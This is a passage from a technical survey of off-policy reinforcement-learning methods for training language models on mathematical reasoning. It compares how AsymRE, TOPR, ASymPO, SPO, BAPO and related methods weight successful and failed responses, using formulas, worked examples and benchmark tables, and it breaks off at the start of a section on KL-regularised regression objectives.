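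The theorems also assume that each round runs until the policy converges, whereas real training stops each round after a fixed number of updates. The second theorem keeps V constant across rounds, while the language-model version recalculates it from each new group, so the baseline rises as the model improves.

The moving baseline happens to help in the three-response example. If V is always 0.1 below the current average, the best response has a probability of 0.10 after one round, 0.46 after two and 1 after three. If V is only 0.05 below the average, the first round eliminates the best response.

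### A preference for successes or a penalty for leaving old data

Yao and colleagues explain AsymRE differently. Lowering the baseline by β = −δV is equivalent to adding the penalty β KL(µ ‖ π) described earlier. In this account, AsymRE works because the penalty limits how far the policy can move, and the extra weight on successes is a by-product.

This also explains the threshold. The objective penalizes moving away from µ when δV is negative, does neither when δV = 0, and rewards moving away when δV is positive. Even with the penalty, training still makes old failed responses less likely if their reward is below V, because their total weight is negative.

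Both accounts describe the same loss, so no experiment with AsymRE alone can show which is right, but they imply different changes to the method. If the benefit comes from extra weight on successes, the positive advantage for eight wrong answers to the same prompt is an unwanted side effect, and a trainer should set it to zero. If the benefit comes from the penalty, those answers are useful because training on them keeps the model from changing much on prompts where it has no success to learn from. Running AsymRE with and without the shift on such prompts would test this directly.

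Cao and colleagues develop the penalty interpretation into a guarantee for training on a fixed set of old responses. They link the lower baseline to *pessimism*, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on stored data. Old data contain little information about responses that µ rarely produced, so a policy can drift towards responses that only appear to be good. A pessimistic method assumes that responses with little data are worse than they appear.

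Under certain conditions, training with the lowered baseline is equivalent to a game. For each policy, an opponent chooses the reward model that makes the policy score worst while still agreeing with the old data. Training selects the policy that does best against this opponent. A policy gains little from moving towards responses that the data do not cover, because the opponent can assign them low rewards.

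Lowering the baseline weakens the requirement on the data. With the group average as the baseline, the guarantee requires old responses that cover what every candidate policy might do. With the lower baseline, the trained policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any policy the data cover. The possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

Cao's team analyses a modified AsymRE, in which the reward includes a KL penalty towards a reference model. The proof depends on this penalty, and Arnal's experiments did not use one. The proof also makes the shift smaller as the dataset grows. For m responses per prompt it is

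β = (m − 1) / (2m√n)

With eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, the formula gives a shift of about 0.004. Arnal's team recommends a shift more than ten times larger, even after adjusting for the difference in reward scale. The formula comes from a worst-case bound, so it is more reliable for showing that the shift should shrink with more data than for setting its exact size.

### Tests by other teams

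Yao and colleagues tested AsymRE on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They found that it worked both when the trainer refreshed µ only occasionally, as in the original experiments, and when every batch waited in a queue before use.

Lei and colleagues report results less favourable to AsymRE. They added a variant of it to the MinPRO comparison described earlier, using the 8-billion-parameter model and responses 32 to 47 updates old. The table breaks the averages down by benchmark.

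| Benchmark | GRPO | AsymRE variant | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 63.3% | 58.8% | 82.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.1% | 22.0% | 36.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.5% | 14.2% | 30.3% |
| MATH-500 | 70.2% | 79.2% | 86.5% |
| Olympiad | 40.4% | 43.8% | 56.5% |
| Minerva | 29.0% | 34.9% | 33.6% |
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Average | 46.4% | 48.4% | 59.4% |

The AsymRE variant beat GRPO by two points on average but did worse on all three AMC and AIME competition sets. It also scored well below CISPO and M2PO. With responses 64 to 79 updates old, it led GRPO by only 0.2 points.

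However, this variant differs considerably from the method that Arnal's team recommends. Lei's team calculated the advantage as

Aᵢ = [rᵢ − (mean − α(mean − min))] / std

with α = 0.5, where the mean, minimum and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The baseline is therefore halfway between the group's average and its lowest reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, the distance from the average to the minimum is twice the success rate, so the shift before division by the standard deviation equals the success rate itself. It is 0.125 when one response in eight is correct, 0.5 when four are and 0.875 when seven are. The recommended shift is 0.1 in every case.

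On half-solved prompts, Lei's setting thus corresponds to δV = −0.5, the most cautious value in the original experiments, where the model learned more slowly. On easier prompts, it lowers the baseline further than Arnal's team ever tested. When seven of eight responses are correct, it halves the weight of the failure but makes the weight of each success 4.5 times as large. Much of the extra training signal therefore goes to problems the model can already solve, which might explain why the variant gained on GSM8K's school problems and lost on the competition problems.

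Unlike AsymRE, the variant never lowers the baseline below the lowest reward in the group, so it never trains the model to repeat failures. When all the responses have the same reward, it doesn't shift the baseline.

The comparison shows that a large reduction in the baseline is a poor substitute for importance ratios in this system. It did not include a shift of −0.1, which would have changed GRPO's advantages much less.

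Decugis and colleagues give almost the opposite advice about failures. They kept the group average as the baseline and divided the negative advantages by a constant, which changes the balance between successes and failures by the same factor on every prompt. In these runs, giving more weight to successes made the entropy collapse, while giving more weight to failures raised it. They recommend starting with an equal balance and increasing the weight on failures only if the entropy collapses. They gave failures two to about three times the normal weight in their 7-billion-parameter runs and 1.25 times in their 32-billion-parameter run.

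The age of the responses may explain the difference. Their analysis assumes that the current policy generated the data, but penalising failures is more likely to cause the squeezing effect described earlier when the responses are old. Penalising failures more heavily could therefore raise entropy with fresh data and lower it with old data. Neither team tested this explanation.

The two methods also treat failures differently. Dividing the negative advantages by a very large number leaves only the successes to learn from, so the model narrows towards the correct answers it is already most likely to give. Lowering the baseline a long way makes the model imitate every sample from µ, which preserves the old policy's variety along with its mistakes.

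Entropy is also an imperfect measure of the variety that Arnal's team wanted to preserve. Decugis and colleagues found that settings with higher entropy tended to produce less diverse output. A model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same solution, or over tokens that don't lead to a solution, without finding more ways to solve the problem.

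## Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE: fading out failures

AsymRE lowers the weight of failures by an amount that stays the same however unlikely they become. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, starts each failure at full weight and reduces that weight as the current policy becomes less likely to write the response. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, the expected update is

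Σ_successes µ(y) ∇log π(y) − Σ_failures µ(y) min(π(y)/µ(y), 1) ∇log π(y)

A success has a weight of 1 whatever its current probability. A failure's weight is the importance ratio of the whole response, capped at 1.

In the earlier example, a failure's probability fell from 0.3 to 0.001, but naive REINFORCE still pushes its logit down with a strength of about 0.3. TOPR multiplies this by 0.001/0.3, which leaves about 0.001, the same as the on-policy push. The two pushes match for any failure that has become less likely than it was under µ, because µ(y) then cancels.

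TOPR keeps successes at full weight, even when they have become unlikely under the current policy. Suppose a correct response had a probability of 0.01 under µ, and updates on other responses have since lowered it to 0.0001. Full importance weighting would push the probability up with a strength of only 0.0001, so it would recover slowly. Under TOPR, the strength is still about 0.01.

### Four truncation limits

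Le Roux and colleagues describe TOPR as one of a family of methods. Each method clips the importance ratios of successes to the range [a⁺, b⁺] and those of failures to [a⁻, b⁻], then uses the clipped ratios as weights.

| Method | Successes: a⁺ to b⁺ | Failures: a⁻ to b⁻ | Drawback that TOPR is meant to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only training | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | learns nothing from failures |
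| Naive REINFORCE | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | objective has no upper limit |
| Full importance sampling | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | noisy updates and slow learning |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | slow learning |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | – |

The upper limits are ordinary caps on the ratios. The lower limit for successes, a⁺, keeps the model learning from correct responses that have become unlikely. PPO is not in this family, because its clipping removes a response's gradient outside the range instead of limiting its weight.

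### When the objective has an upper limit

All these updates follow the gradient of an objective in which each response contributes µ(y) r(y) h(ρ), where ρ is its importance ratio and h is the *taper function*:

- h(ρ) = a(1 + log(ρ/a)) if ρ is below a
- h(ρ) = ρ if ρ is between a and b
- h(ρ) = b(1 + log(ρ/b)) if ρ is above b

Proposition 3.2 in the paper concerns only a⁻, the lower limit for failures. The objective is bounded above if a⁻ is zero, but not if a⁻ is positive and any response has a negative reward.

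Even a small minimum weight a⁻ for failures brings back the problem of naive REINFORCE. With a⁻ = 0, an unlikely failure contributes −π(y) to the objective, which can never rise above zero. With a⁻ = 0.1, it contributes −0.1 µ(y)(1 + log(10ρ)) once its ratio ρ is below 0.1, and this grows by about 0.23 µ(y) with every further tenfold fall in its probability.

A policy can settle even if its objective has no upper limit, as AsymRE's tabular results showed. An objective that has an upper limit also doesn't necessarily match the average reward. In the simple case where every response has its own logit and rewards are +1 and −1, TOPR's objective has the same optimum as success-only training, so the failures affect only how fast the policy improves.

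Including failures can make learning much faster. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and µ gives the right one a probability of 0.1. At the first update, successes and failures each push the right answer's logit up by 0.09, so including failures doubles the step. Once the current policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, successes push by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and failures by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes the step six times as long as with successes alone. If µ had given the right answer a probability of 0.9, including failures would never do much more than double the step. Failures therefore help most on prompts the old model rarely solved.

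Training on failures also limits side effects on responses outside the batch. Training on a success lowers the probability of correct responses that the trainer did not sample, and training on a failure restores some of it. Le Roux and colleagues show that with one success and one failure, these effects partly cancel, so more of the change falls on the sampled responses.

With graded rewards, TOPR may not lead to the best policy. Cao and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, the best policy can be a fixed point of such an update only if the weights at that policy are proportional to the full importance ratios. For example, suppose µ gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 to two responses with rewards of 0.8 and 1, and all other responses have a reward of 0. TOPR's objective is then highest when the policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, although always choosing the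 second would give a higher expected reward.

### Experiments with Llama 3 8B

Le Roux's team trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on MATH. The starting model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 32 to each MATH problem, each at most 512 tokens long. The team then trained on these solutions in a single pass without refreshing µ, so the last ones were stale by almost the whole length of the run. They used no KL penalty.

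On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. PPO soon stopped improving because most responses had moved outside its clipping range. This was a hard test for PPO, which is normally run for only a few updates before sampling again. DPO, trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, did better but finished well below TOPR.

Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced the number of solutions without a recognisable final answer. Part of its advantage therefore came from learning the required format. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's single-attempt accuracy.

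The comparison between naive REINFORCE and TOPR is the clearest evidence for fading out failures, because the two methods differ only in a⁻. With the same rollouts and rewards and no baseline, naive REINFORCE collapsed while TOPR kept improving.

The team also removed the failures from the GSM8K data. Training on only the successes was stable, but the resulting model was clearly less accurate than one trained with TOPR on all the data. Most of the difference came from test problems that the model solved in few or none of its attempts, which fits the two-answer example above. The success-only run also had about a third less data to train on.

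In another experiment, TOPR trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions to MATH problems. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution was verified four times, which gave 480,000 training examples. The last column of the table shows how often the final answer was right when it was chosen by a vote among 32 solutions, weighted by the verifier's scores. Without a verifier, the answer was chosen by simple majority vote.

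| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Unreadable verdicts | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 32.6% | 34.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with TOPR | 70.9% | 0.9% | 61.5% |

Part of the gain again comes from formatting. Assuming unreadable verdicts were counted as wrong, about 50% of the untrained verifier's readable verdicts were correct, compared with about 72% of the trained verifier's. The experiment shows that TOPR can train a useful verifier, but it did not compare TOPR with any other training method.

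### Which parts of the weighting matter

Importance sampling without truncation did as well as TOPR in the default GSM8K set-up. Its gradients grew steadily longer as training became more off-policy, but the trainer used *gradient clipping*, a common safeguard that shortens any gradient longer than a set length. It also helped that only about a third of the rollouts were failures.

To expose the difference between TOPR and full importance sampling, Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened gradient clipping by raising the maximum gradient length from 1 to 100. TOPR did worse than before but still improved on the starting model. Full importance sampling made the model worse, and its share of bad solutions rose from 12% to 31%. Truncation therefore protects training under harder conditions, but it may be unnecessary with ordinary gradient clipping.

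Giving successes full weight also has a limited benefit. Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with truncated importance sampling, which fades out successes as well as failures, while varying the balance between the two. When successes had most of the weight, the methods performed almost equally. When successes had very little, updates on failures also lowered the probability of correct responses, and only TOPR recovered. Truncated importance sampling still reached the highest accuracy of any run, by a small margin. The researchers suggest that it trades some robustness for better peak performance.

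In ordinary asynchronous training, how samples are weighted may hardly matter. In *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rollouts up to 2 or up to 8 model versions old. TOPR, truncated importance sampling, CISPO and plain GRPO all reached about the same accuracy as synchronous training. They also added a version of TOPR with adjustable weights for successes and failures, and they found it more stable.

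On long reasoning problems, TOPR might also fade out many failures after very small changes to the policy, which would make it little different from success-only training. If the current policy gives each token of a failure a probability 1% lower than µ did, a failure of 500 tokens has a weight of about 0.007, and one of 2,000 tokens has a weight of about two billionths. The GSM8K and MATH runs could not show this effect, because they capped responses at 512 tokens.

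### The effective share of successes

The balance between successes and failures depends on the baseline as well as on the data. Let p be the share of successes in the dataset. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline V between −1 and 1, the total weight is p(1 − V) for successes and (1 − p)(1 + V) for failures, so the *effective share of successes* is

p(1 − V) / [p(1 − V) + (1 − p)(1 + V)] = p(1 − V) / (1 + (1 − 2p)V)

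If half the rollouts are correct and V = 0.8, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the denominator is 1. The effective share of correct rollouts is therefore 10%, the same as in a dataset with one success in ten and no baseline. At V = −1, the share is 100%.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on two sets of 50,000 GSM8K rollouts, one with 10% successes and the other with 50%. They varied the effective share from 1% to 100% by changing the baseline. With both sets, TOPR was most accurate at an effective share of about 10–20%, and accuracy fell markedly above 50%. The best range was similar on MATH. The effective share therefore mattered more than the actual one, although choosing the rollouts worked slightly better than changing the baseline.

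They used this result to select data for repeated rounds of training. In each round the model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. They kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen failures, a scheme they call *Anna Karenina sampling*. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so at most 15% of a batch of 50,000 solutions could be correct.

This selection reached 79.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for randomly chosen rollouts. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model solved few problems, so losing successes did more harm.

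### Why TOPR and AsymRE favour opposite balances

An effective share of successes of 10–20% means that failures start with four to nine times the total weight of successes. AsymRE's recommended setting instead gives successes more weight than failures. Decugis and colleagues show that when the baseline is the group average, successes and failures have equal total weight on every prompt that has both. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 raises the effective share of successes to 55% when half the responses to a prompt are correct, and to 64% when one in eight is correct. Raising the baseline above the group average reduces the share below 50%, which led to collapse in the experiments of Arnal and colleagues.

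The most likely explanation is that the effective share describes TOPR only at the start. Suppose successes begin with 10% of the weight. When the average failure has an importance ratio of 0.1, the failures' weight falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the successes' share rises to 53%. At an average ratio of 0.01, their share is 92%. Under AsymRE, old failures keep their weight until the trainer refreshes µ, so failures that dominate at the start continue to dominate.

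*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang et al., 2026) provides theoretical support for this. Let W⁺ and W⁻ be the total weights of successes and failures in a fixed set of old data. Without fading, the policy can have a stable resting point only if W⁻ is smaller than W⁺. This is the same threshold as AsymRE's, because W⁺ − W⁻ equals V^µ − V.

Huo and colleagues study a policy that draws continuous actions from a bell curve. They prove that if the weight of failures fades to zero as they become less likely, the policy eventually moves back towards the successes, however large W⁻ is. Multiplying the weight of every failure by the same constant has this effect only if it makes the failures' total weight smaller than W⁺.

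The result is weaker for a policy that chooses among separate options, as a language model does. Repeated updates on one failure reduce its probability exponentially if the updates don't fade. With a weight like TOPR's, the probability still falls, but much more slowly, eventually in proportion to one over the number of updates.

Huo's team also tested which failures cause collapse, using a small artificial task with continuous actions. Removing the updates from failures far from the current policy prevented collapse, while removing those from nearby failures made little difference. Scaling down the updates from all failures, which is closer to what AsymRE does, also prevented collapse.

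In another test on this task, a moderate weight on failures gave a higher reward than training on successes alone, and a large weight caused collapse. The team had deliberately placed the best action beyond the successes, on the side away from the nearby failures, so the test shows that failures can contain useful information but not how often they do in real data.

The closest thing to a direct comparison trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown arithmetic puzzles. All methods used the same fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions. The team that ran the comparison also developed one of the methods, DRPO (Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization), which keeps failures at full weight until they become unlikely enough, then fades them out.

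| Method | Solved when choosing the most likely tokens | Solved at least once in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| AsymRE | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| TOPR variant | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| DRPO | 7.6% | 15.7% |

AsymRE and the TOPR variant performed almost equally well. However, the variant estimated its reference policy during training instead of using the fixed probabilities under µ, and the team tuned each method's settings separately, so the comparison does not show whether fading changes the best balance between successes and failures.

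A second possible explanation is that Le Roux's team used one baseline for the whole dataset, whereas AsymRE uses a separate one for each prompt. With a single baseline V, a prompt with success rate p has a total weight of 1 + (1 − 2p)V. At V = 0.8, a prompt the model solves 10% of the time has a weight of 1.64, and one it solves 90% of the time has 0.36. With AsymRE and no shift, both prompts have a weight of 0.36.

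Filling a dataset with failures has a similar effect, because most failures come from hard prompts. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that a focus on hard problems may help explain why a low effective share works well. TOPR's best range could therefore partly reflect which problems it trains on rather than how much it learns from failures.

Using one baseline for every problem also helps explain why naive REINFORCE collapsed on GSM8K. By AsymRE's rule for a single problem, training is stable when the baseline is below the average reward. The baseline of 0 was far too high for a problem with 2 correct solutions out of 16, where the average reward was −0.75. It was well below the average only across all problems, where about two thirds of rollouts were successes and the average reward was roughly 0.33. TOPR had the same baseline on the same problems and did not collapse, which again suggests that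 fading kept it stable.

A direct experiment would train the same model on the same rollouts with and without fading, while varying the effective share of successes from about 10% to 90%. It would keep each prompt's total weight constant, so that changing the balance did not also change the emphasis on hard problems. It would also vary how often the trainer refreshes µ, because fading has no effect while every ratio is 1.

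If fading explains the conflict, the best share of successes should be about the same for both methods when rollouts are fresh. As rollouts age, it should rise above 50% without fading but stay low with fading. If the emphasis on hard problems explains the conflict instead, TOPR's preference for failures should shrink or disappear once every prompt has the same weight, even with fading.

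## Other ways to treat successes and failures differently

TOPR needs the probability of each response under the old policy, and AsymRE needs someone to choose how far to lower the baseline. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither. Asymmetric-Scale Policy Optimization (ASymPO), which is different from AsymRE despite the similar name, keeps the group average as the baseline and sets each response's weight from its probability under the current policy.

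### Balancing the losses

For a response of n tokens, ASymPO starts from the average negative log-probability per token:

S = −(1/n) Σ log π(yₜ)

An S of 0.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.61, and an S of 2 to about 0.14. Without any correction for staleness, the loss for a group of G responses is

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ Sᵢ

The advantages Aᵢ sum to zero, so successes and failures contribute equally to the loss if their values of S are similar. Liu and colleagues assume that these values are roughly similar when the old policy generates the responses. Later updates make the old failures less likely, which raises their S, so the contributions are no longer equal.

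Suppose a group contains one success with S = 0.5 and one failure with S = 2. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The success contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum, and the failure contributes −0.5 × 2 = −1. ASymPO divides each response's loss by its own S, so the contributions become +0.5 and −0.5. It holds the divisor constant when computing the gradient, so the success's gradient doubles and the failure's halves.

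The division balances the losses but not the updates. Before the division, the gradient of each response has a multiplier of 0.5, whatever its S. The failure still gives a larger push to the logits, because its tokens are less likely and the softmax moves a token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability. If every token had the typical probability for its response, the pushes per unit of advantage would be 0.39 for the success and 0.86 for the failure before the division, and 0.79 and 0.43 after it. ASymPO therefore tilts the update towards the response that is more likely under the current policy, which here is the success.

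ASymPO therefore reduces the weight of failures much more gradually than TOPR. If S rises from 0.50 to 0.51 for a 500-token failure, TOPR cuts the failure's weight from 1 to about 0.007, while ASymPO cuts it by only 2%. Under ASymPO, the failure's contribution to the implied objective grows like log S, which still has no upper limit. ASymPO also gives less weight to unlikely successes, whereas TOPR keeps them at full weight.

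Liu and colleagues suggest an extra safeguard for practical use. Tokens in failures stop contributing to the gradient once their probability falls below a limit between 0.01 and 0.05, and tokens in successes stop once their probability exceeds a limit between 0.95 and 0.99. The lower limit would by itself keep old failures from being pushed down indefinitely, so it would be useful to compare against the uncorrected loss with only this safeguard.

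### A constant weight for failures

The same team tested a simpler method, SPO (Scaled Policy Optimization), which multiplies the advantage of every failure by a constant α. A value of 1 gives the uncorrected loss, and 0 leaves only the successes. Successes and failures start with equal total weight in each group, so the team's choice of 0.2 gives successes 83% of the weight on every prompt that has both. SPO reduces every failure's weight by the same factor, no matter how likely the model still is to produce it.

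They trained three models asynchronously on 4,000 problems from MATH, with eight responses per problem and at most 4,096 tokens per response. They then repeated the experiment with the smallest model, using 4,000 problems from another dataset, DAPO-Math. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on a single attempt and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

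| Model and training data | GRPO | SPO | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH | 37.5%, 54.6% | 36.4%, 53.9% | 37.0%, 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 30.8%, 46.1% | 29.6%, 45.3% | 31.7%, 49.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 45.5%, 60.9% | 45.5%, 58.1% | 45.1%, 58.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DAPO-Math | 37.2%, 54.7% | 38.1%, 57.5% | 38.7%, 56.8% |

The uncorrected loss collapsed in all four settings, and so did GPG, another method without importance ratios. SPO and ASymPO remained stable, which is the clearest result. The differences in accuracy are small and inconsistent. On Llama, ASymPO beats GRPO in single-attempt accuracy, but the two are level without AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. ASymPO also does not consistently beat SPO, so the experiments give little reason to prefer an adaptive weight to a well-chosen constant.

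The main benefit of SPO and ASymPO is a simpler training system. GRPO needs the sampler to send the trainer the probability of every token, matched to the right model version, and errors or numerical differences in those probabilities distort the importance ratios. SPO and ASymPO, like AsymRE, need only the text and its reward, so they could also use responses from models whose probabilities are unavailable.

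The drawback is that S does not measure how far the current policy has moved from the old one. S may be high because training has made a failure unlikely, or because the text was unusual from the start. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the two policies are very far apart, the current probabilities may not contain enough information to correct the mismatch.

### Dropping failures that have become unlikely

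The rule in *DeepSeek-V3.2* does measure how far the policy has moved, and uses that measurement to remove whole responses. It drops a response from the update when both of these conditions hold:

A < 0 and (1/n) Σ log(µ(yₜ)/π(yₜ)) > δ

The first condition restricts the rule to failures. The second holds when the response's tokens have become less likely, on average, by more than the threshold δ. With δ = 0.1, for example, the trainer drops a failure once its typical token probability has fallen by about 10%. It keeps failures that have become more likely.

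The technical report gives no value for δ. The training library Swift includes the same rule but leaves it off unless the user sets a threshold.

DeepSeek says it uses the rule because a model benefits most from learning from its own mistakes, while failures from a very different policy can mislead or destabilise training. The probabilities under µ come directly from the sampling software, so the rule also catches failures affected by numerical mismatch. DeepSeek gives no measurements of the rule's separate effect.

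DeepSeek's rule averages over tokens, so it is less sensitive to length than TOPR. If every token of a 2,000-token failure is 1% less likely than before, TOPR gives the failure almost no weight. The average in DeepSeek's rule is 0.01, so the failure keeps its full weight unless δ is below that.

However, positive and negative log-ratios can cancel in this average. *CARM* gives a real example of 8,619 tokens in which the average size of the log-ratios was almost ten times the size of their signed average. CARM (Cancellation-Aware Response Masking) therefore averages the sizes of the log-ratios, ignoring their signs, and drops any response for which this average is too large, whether it is a success or a failure.

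On a 9-billion-parameter model, CARM averaged 70.4% on four mathematics benchmarks. A version that let the changes cancel averaged 67.3%, and GRPO without either rule averaged 64.1%.

When the CARM team applied their measure to failures only, accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 60.3%, about ten points below GRPO with no dropping rule. This result is evidence against this particular setting more than against DeepSeek's idea. CARM dropped about 52% of all responses in the main run on this model. A threshold that strict, applied only to failures, probably removes a large share of them, so the successes dominate the update. DeepSeek's rule would drop far fewer failures if δ were high enough to catch only extreme cases.

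### Moving the clipping limits

BAPO (Balanced Policy Optimization with Adaptive Clipping) works on individual tokens. Xi and colleagues designed it to stop failures from dominating the loss, a problem described earlier. Before every update, BAPO adjusts both clipping limits until successes supply at least 40% of the loss or the limits reach the end of their permitted range.

BAPO's upper limit starts at 1.2 and can rise to 3.0 in steps of 0.05. Its lower limit starts at 0.6 and can rise to 0.9 in steps of 0.02. Raising the limits includes more tokens from successes and excludes tokens from failures earlier. If the limits reach 2.0 and 0.9, for example, a token from a success still contributes after its probability has risen by half, although a fixed limit of 1.2 would have excluded it. A token from a failure stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 10%, instead of 40% at the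 starting limit.

Xi and colleagues explain the benefit through entropy. They derive a rule for how each kind of token changes it:

| | Token is already likely | Token is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| From a success | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| From a failure | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Fixed clipping leaves many unlikely tokens in successes out of the update, though training on them would have raised entropy. BAPO keeps some of these tokens and leaves out more of the unlikely tokens in failures.

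The main tests used two mathematics models that the team had already trained on worked solutions, and allowed responses of up to 64,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 59.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 7B, BAPO | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| 32B, before reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 78.1% |
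| 32B, GRPO | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| 32B, BAPO | 87.1% | 80.0% |

BAPO beat GRPO by one to three points in each comparison. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy on MATH from 58.4% to 66.0%. It also outperformed GRPO at several levels of staleness, and was more stable when different versions of the model wrote different parts of a response. Xi's team did not tune the 40% target or the permitted ranges carefully, so other settings might work better. Unlike ASymPO, BAPO needs the old policy's token probabilities.

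### The case for keeping failures

All these methods limit the influence of failures, but Zhu and colleagues found that a model can learn well from failures alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and the table gives its pass@k at the smallest and largest k they tested.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
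| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Successes at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, training on failures alone gave almost all of GRPO's single-attempt gain without losing any of the original model's pass@256, while training on successes alone lost nearly six points at pass@256. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable because one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

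The contrast was sharper on Qwen3 4B, trained with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off. Training on failures alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with thinking switched on. Training on successes alone did not improve accuracy.

Weighted-REINFORCE, in the last row of the table, keeps failures at full weight and multiplies successes by 0.1. If half the responses are correct, successes have about 9% of the total weight, close to the 10–20% that worked best for TOPR at the start of training. SPO does nearly the reverse, multiplying failures by 0.2.

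These results don't contradict the asymmetric methods, because the failures were almost fresh. Zhu and colleagues describe their training as on-policy, but they sampled responses to 1,024 problems at a time and updated the model on 256 of them at a time, so the oldest responses were three updates old. They also used importance ratios and clipping, so a token in a failure stopped contributing once its probability had fallen by 20%.

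This freshness matters because, without a correction for staleness, the updates that make an old failure less likely do not shrink as the model stops making that mistake.

The entropy rule from Xi's team gives another reason. Fresh failures consist mostly of likely tokens, and penalising those raises entropy. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy stayed close to the original model's when they trained on failures alone. As failures age, their tokens become unlikely, and penalising them starts to lower entropy.

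Even with fresh samples, accuracy fell noticeably over hundreds of updates when the models trained only on failures, but not when they also trained on successes at one tenth weight. The experiments included only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics.

A failure may be useful even if the current model didn't produce it. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then uses them to improve the main model. These failures are off-policy from the start, but they may resemble mistakes the main model could still make. That suggests judging an old failure by how likely the current model is to produce it, as TOPR and DeepSeek's rule do, instead of by its age.

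## Objectives that do not require fresh samples

The methods so far start from a policy gradient and change how much each stale response counts. Another approach first derives the policy that training should produce, then fits the model to it by regression. In principle, the data for this fit can come from any policy, so stale responses need no correction.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

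Suppose the aim is to earn a high reward without moving far from the behaviour policy:

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ µ)

This penalty averages over responses from π, whereas the one implied by AsymRE's lower baseline averages over responses from µ. The best policy is

π*(y) = µ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_µ[exp(r(y)/β)]

It multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/µ(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

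β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π = π*. The highest possible value of the objective is therefore V* = β log Z, the *optimal value* of the prompt. In terms of V*, the best policy satisfies

β log(π*(y)/µ(y)) = r(y) − V*

This equation holds for each response separately, so a trainer can fit it on any response with a known probability under µ. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that any data covering all of µ's possible responses lead to the same π*, provided the model can represent π* exactly. If it cannot, the source of the data matters, because the model fits the equation best on the responses that appear most often in the data.

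### The squared loss and the group estimate

Ritter and colleagues turn the equation into a training method called OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy). For G responses sampled from µ, the trainer minimises

Σ [ β log(π(yᵢ)/µ(yᵢ)) − (rᵢ − V̂) ]²

where V̂ is an estimate of V* from the same group:

V̂ = β log[ (1/G) Σ exp(rᵢ/β) ]

V* depends only on µ and the rewards, so we can estimate it from the group without a second network. The table shows a group of four responses, one that succeeds with a reward of 1 and three that fail with a reward of 0. The last two columns give the factor by which each response's probability should change.

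| β | V̂ | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure | Target factor, success | Target factor, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.861 | +0.139 | −0.861 | 4.00 | 0.0002 |
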